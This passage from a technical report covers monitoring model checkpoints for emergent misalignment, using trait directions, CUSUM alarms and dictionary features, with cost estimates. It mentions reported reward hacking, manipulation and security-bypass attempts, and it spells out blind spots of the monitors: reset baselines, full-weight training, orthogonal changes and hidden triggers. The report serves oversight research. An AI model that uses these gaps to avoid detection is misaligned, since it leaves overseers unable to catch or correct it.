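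| Optimizer state and training settings | Starting a branch from the old version without changing how it trains |
| Activations on fixed probe data | Fitting a crosscoder to old and new versions, or checking whether a feature turned |
| Several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts | Comparing outputs and estimating how much one version's answers vary by chance |
| A sample of the new training data, with dates | Stage-wise diffing, control branches and searches for the source of a behaviour |
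| The dictionary and the measured effects of disabling its main features | Separating a change in the model from a change in the dictionary or in a feature's use |

Apart from the optimizer state, the weights take the most space, so operators may have to delete some of them. A model with 6.9 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At Composer's pace, keeping every version for a week and then one a week for a year would mean storing about 86 versions, or roughly 1.2 terabytes. Operators should keep the fully tested versions permanently, along with the optimizer state for any checkpoint they might want to branch from.

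Activations take much less space. For 100,000 probe tokens and one layer with 768 dimensions, they take about 150 megabytes per version, so operators could keep them even for versions whose weights they delete. Operators can fit a new dictionary to the saved activations, but without the weights they can't run causal tests or find out how a version would have responded to an input outside the probe data. If a user reports next month that CodeBot has started to help with a new kind of attack, operators will need the stored weights to find out which earlier versions would have helped too.

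## Trials of monitoring during training

Operators can examine stored checkpoints later, but a monitor has to assess each new checkpoint as it arrives. Few researchers have tested whether internal measurements can be used this way. The most thorough trial concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

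### Seven directions watched during fine-tuning

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights (LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices.

Before fine-tuning, they found a direction in each model's activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired every prompt with the same 30 questions. The trait's direction $d_t$ is the average activation under the encouraging prompts minus the average under the discouraging ones, scaled to length 1.

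Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations into one vector, $\bar h$. The reading for each trait is

$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{now}} - \bar h_{\text{base}})\cdot d_t$$

They divided these readings by the length of $\bar h_{\text{base}}$ to make models comparable. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings. To measure the actual rate, another language model, GPT-4o, graded the checkpoint's answers to 72 open-ended questions. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, and the monitor flagged it if the predicted rate was above 6%.

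The researchers calibrated a separate monitor for each model on 48 runs in total, covering insecure code, harmful compliance, bad medical advice and ordinary mathematics. They tested the monitors on 36 runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with sinister associations. These runs gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The monitors missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. Random forests given other measurements did worse:

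| What the random forest used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Only the main direction of drift within those seven | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a frozen sparse autoencoder | 40.1% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The autoencoder result is a weak test of frozen dictionaries. The autoencoder had 256 features for activations with about 4,000 dimensions, whereas the dictionaries fitted to Pythia had tens of thousands of features. The researchers also applied it to the average activation over all 115 prompts, which blurs features that are active on only a few. Even so, a dangerous checkpoint scored higher than a safe one 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the trait directions, so many of the autoencoder's misses were due to the choice of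 threshold.

The labels are also noisy near the threshold. If all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned answers (5.6%) give a label of "safe" and five (6.9%) give a label of "dangerous".

The monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it first fired at the checkpoint where the dangerous behaviour appeared. It fired earlier in four runs and later in the other four. Its main use is to show which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

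Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether the monitor responds to harmful content or to any fine-tuning. They trained pairs of models on the same prompts about extreme sports, one with reckless answers and the other with safety-conscious answers. In LLaMA, the safe answers moved the seven readings 72% as far as the reckless ones did. The monitors still flagged only 2 of the 216 safe checkpoints and missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones, so the pattern across the seven readings contains information beyond how far they moved.

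### Where the calibration stops working

Two of the three test datasets consist of harmful advice, and so does one of the calibration datasets. When the researchers left the medical advice out of the calibration data and tested on it instead, the monitors missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for LLaMA and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. In a later analysis, they removed every advice dataset from the calibration data but added the extreme-sports and number-sequence runs, and the monitors missed only 7.6%. Without the extreme-sports runs, the monitors missed 68%, partly because the calibration data then had no dangerous checkpoints from Qwen or Gemma.

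Transfer to other models and training methods was uneven:

| Change from the calibration runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights from another family | Missed none of 49 dangerous checkpoints |
| Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights | Missed all 55; after calibration on its own runs, missed 16% |
| Training all the weights instead of using LoRA | Missed 22% |
| Starting from an already misaligned model | Never fired |

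The last two rows matter most for a live model. When the researchers trained all the weights, drift reached its full size within 10 steps instead of about 60, so the monitors had learned the wrong relation between distance and danger. The monitors probably failed on misaligned starting points because they measured drift from the start of the run. If the operators of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, reset the starting point at every update, the monitors would never detect a slow decline.

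Longer runs caused false alarms too. During 626 steps of training on a harmless dataset, an alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the step number and the drift per step reduced this to at most 2.8% for any model, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in a matching harmful run. But a live model's step count grows without limit, so it will eventually exceed the step counts in the calibration runs.

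The false-alarm rate may also look better in the study than it would in use, because nearly half the test checkpoints were dangerous. If one in 200 of CodeBot's checkpoints were dangerous and the monitor kept the same error rates, only about one flag in five would be correct.

### Alarms that missed a known loss

An alarm can't detect a change that doesn't affect the signal it monitors. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested this on small image encoders, networks that turn pictures into features without labels. A program generated the pictures from three known factors, so Kakati could check at every checkpoint how well the factors could be read from the features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this readability rose, then fell abruptly and stayed down. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling, and most of the eleven label-free signals Kakati tracked kept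 improving.

Kakati then applied three standard change-detection rules to the recorded signals. The best combination of signal and rule, chosen after the results were known, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in 9 of 26 cases, but it also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. One version of a signal detected most declines, but computing it required knowing which factors had generated the images. The experiment covers one image generator and small networks, so it doesn't show how common such declines are.

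Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran activation probes during reinforcement learning of a model with 4 billion weights. They report in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a probe's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its success during training.

### What laboratories have reported

A short search found no account from 2025 or 2026 of a laboratory using an internal measurement of successive checkpoints as an alarm during training. The nearest example is an automated pipeline at Anthropic, described in *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary, the pipeline flagged reinforcement-learning transcripts whose autoencoder features reached the 99th percentile of activation, and found episodes of strategic manipulation and attempts to bypass security.

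This pipeline finds individual transcripts that need review. Whether it could also detect a change in the model depends on how Anthropic sets the percentile cutoff. If the cutoff comes from each new batch of transcripts, about the same share will exceed it every time, even if the model is getting worse. The share could rise if the cutoff were fixed on an earlier checkpoint.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it tested its defences and expanded its monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers.

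### Adding up small changes

The trait-space monitor judges each checkpoint separately, so it can miss a small change that persists. Sequential detection combines evidence from successive readings. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The observer first converts each reading into $z_t$, its distance from the usual value in standard deviations, and then calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

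The allowance $k$ absorbs ordinary variation, and the observer raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A second sum tracks falls in the same way. The rule uses only past readings, so it suits a live model, like the backward-looking definition of a stage.

Suppose $k$ is 0.5, $h$ is 5, and nine successive readings are 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 1.6, 1.1, 2.0, 0.7 and 1.4. The sum stays at zero for two readings, then rises to 0.8, 1.2, 2.3, 2.9, 4.4, 4.6 and 5.5. The alarm comes at the ninth reading, although no single reading is more than two standard deviations from normal.

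*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where generated text stops being faithful to its source, uses the two standard measures of an alarm rule. The average run length to false alarm is the mean number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the number of readings between a change and its alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that CUSUM comes close to the smallest possible worst-case delay for a given limit on false alarms. The University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends setting CUSUM's allowance to half the shift one wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

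The statistics textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms for an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, when watching for both rises and falls. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives nearly the same answer, and also the delay. For one sum, the average number of readings before an alarm is

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

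where $\Delta$ is the true shift minus the allowance. With no shift, $\Delta$ is −0.5 and the result is about 938 readings, or 469 when both sums are running. With a shift of one standard deviation, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and the result is 10.3. Other thresholds give:

| Threshold | Readings between false alarms | Readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | 8 |
| 5 | 470 | 10 |
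| 8 | 9,600 | 16 |
| 12 | 520,000 | 24 |

Cursor's Composer produces a checkpoint every five hours. At that pace, a threshold of 5 would give a false alarm about every 14 weeks and take about two days to catch a shift. A rule that fires whenever one reading is three standard deviations from normal gives a false alarm every 370 readings but takes about 44 readings to catch the same shift.

These figures assume that readings are independent and the normal level is known, which may not hold for a live model. Checkpoints saved close together share much of their random variation, which makes false alarms more frequent. The normal level also has to be estimated. An average of 16 early readings will typically be off by a quarter of a standard deviation, and an error of that size cuts the time between false alarms from about 465 readings to about 140. A measurement that drifts steadily through intrinsic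 development will eventually set off the alarm even if the new data have had no effect.

### A thousand features at once

Testing 1,000 features at each checkpoint, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, should produce about 10 false alarms per checkpoint, or about 340 a week at Composer's pace. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* describes the same problem within a single text, where keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% over about 120 tokens requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

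A separate CUSUM on each feature with a threshold of 5 would still give about two false alarms per check. Raising the threshold to 12 would cut that to about one every 520 checks, while the detection delay would grow only from 10 readings to 24, or about five days. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because many features are inactive on most inputs and occasionally very active, which makes extreme readings more common than the calculation assumes.

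Another approach is to retest the flagged features on new probe inputs. If nothing has changed, the first test flags about 10 features, and the retest should flag only 0.1 of them on average. Retesting removes errors due to the choice of inputs, but removing those due to random movement of the weights requires another checkpoint. Someone also has to interpret the remaining features. Anthropic reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them for things irrelevant to safety, such as syntax.

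### What each measurement takes

The seven readings need only one pass of 115 short prompts through the model, without generating any text. Calibration takes much more compute. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues tested 156 calibration checkpoints with 72 questions each, and graded each of the 11,232 answers twice. With the same number of answers, operators could directly test 156 live checkpoints, or over four weeks of updates at Composer's pace. The monitor therefore reduces behavioural testing only if its calibration stays valid for more than about a month, and the 12 calibration runs take additional compute.

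A local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate takes much more compute because it requires thousands of training-like steps. If we scale Hoogland and colleagues' settings in proportion to model size, one estimate for a model with 6.9 billion weights would take roughly 800 GPU-hours, so finishing within a five-hour cycle would take about 160 GPUs. Shorter chains would need less compute but give less reliable estimates.

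| Measurement | Work for each reading | Access needed | Realistic schedule | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few fixed directions | One pass over short prompts | Activations at one layer | Every update | About 2 days |
| Frozen dictionary | One pass over probe text, plus the encoder | Activations and the dictionary | Every update, until the dictionary goes stale | About 2 days |
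| LLC estimate | Thousands of training-like steps | Weights, gradients and probe data | Daily or weekly for a large model | 10 days to 10 weeks |
| Refitted crosscoder | A full fit on old and new checkpoints | Activations from every version included | Weekly or less often | 10 weeks or more |

The delays assume a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 and updates every five hours. They depend heavily on how often readings are taken, since ten readings take two days at one per update and ten weeks at one per week. They don't show which measurement is most sensitive, because the same change in the model might shift one measurement by three standard deviations and another by none. The delay for a crosscoder can also be much shorter if a large change is obvious in a single fit.

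All four measurements need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for a commercial model. They could still run a behavioural test of 72 questions at every update, but it would detect only behaviour that the questions bring out.

### Changes outside the chosen directions

Projections onto fixed directions are the easiest measurement to repeat, but they are insensitive to changes nobody anticipated. If the average activation moves at right angles to all seven trait directions, every reading stays at zero. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, any seven chosen directions capture only about 4% of the length of a change in a random direction.

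Averaging over prompts also hides changes. If a model starts to behave differently on only one of the 115 prompts, the average moves by less than 1% of the change on that prompt. A behaviour that appears only after a trigger absent from the prompts doesn't affect the average at all, and Nghiem and colleagues say their evaluation can't rule out hidden backdoors.

For example, CodeBot could become better at exploiting vulnerabilities without becoming less honest or more willing to do harm, in which case none of the readings would change.

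The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls tracking known problems one at a time "whack-a-mole". It describes an alternative that flags outputs whose internal representations are far from the usual ones, without specifying the problem in advance. An observer could similarly measure the part of each activation change that lies outside the seven directions.

Such general measurements detect more kinds of change but give less information about whether a change is harmful. In the fine-tuning trial, total distance missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints that the researchers already knew how to define. Harmless training also moves activations a long way, so a sensitive general alarm would keep going off on a live model. Operators could use the general measurements to decide when to refit a dictionary or compare versions in detail. They could then add directions to the regular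 monitor for any new problem they find.
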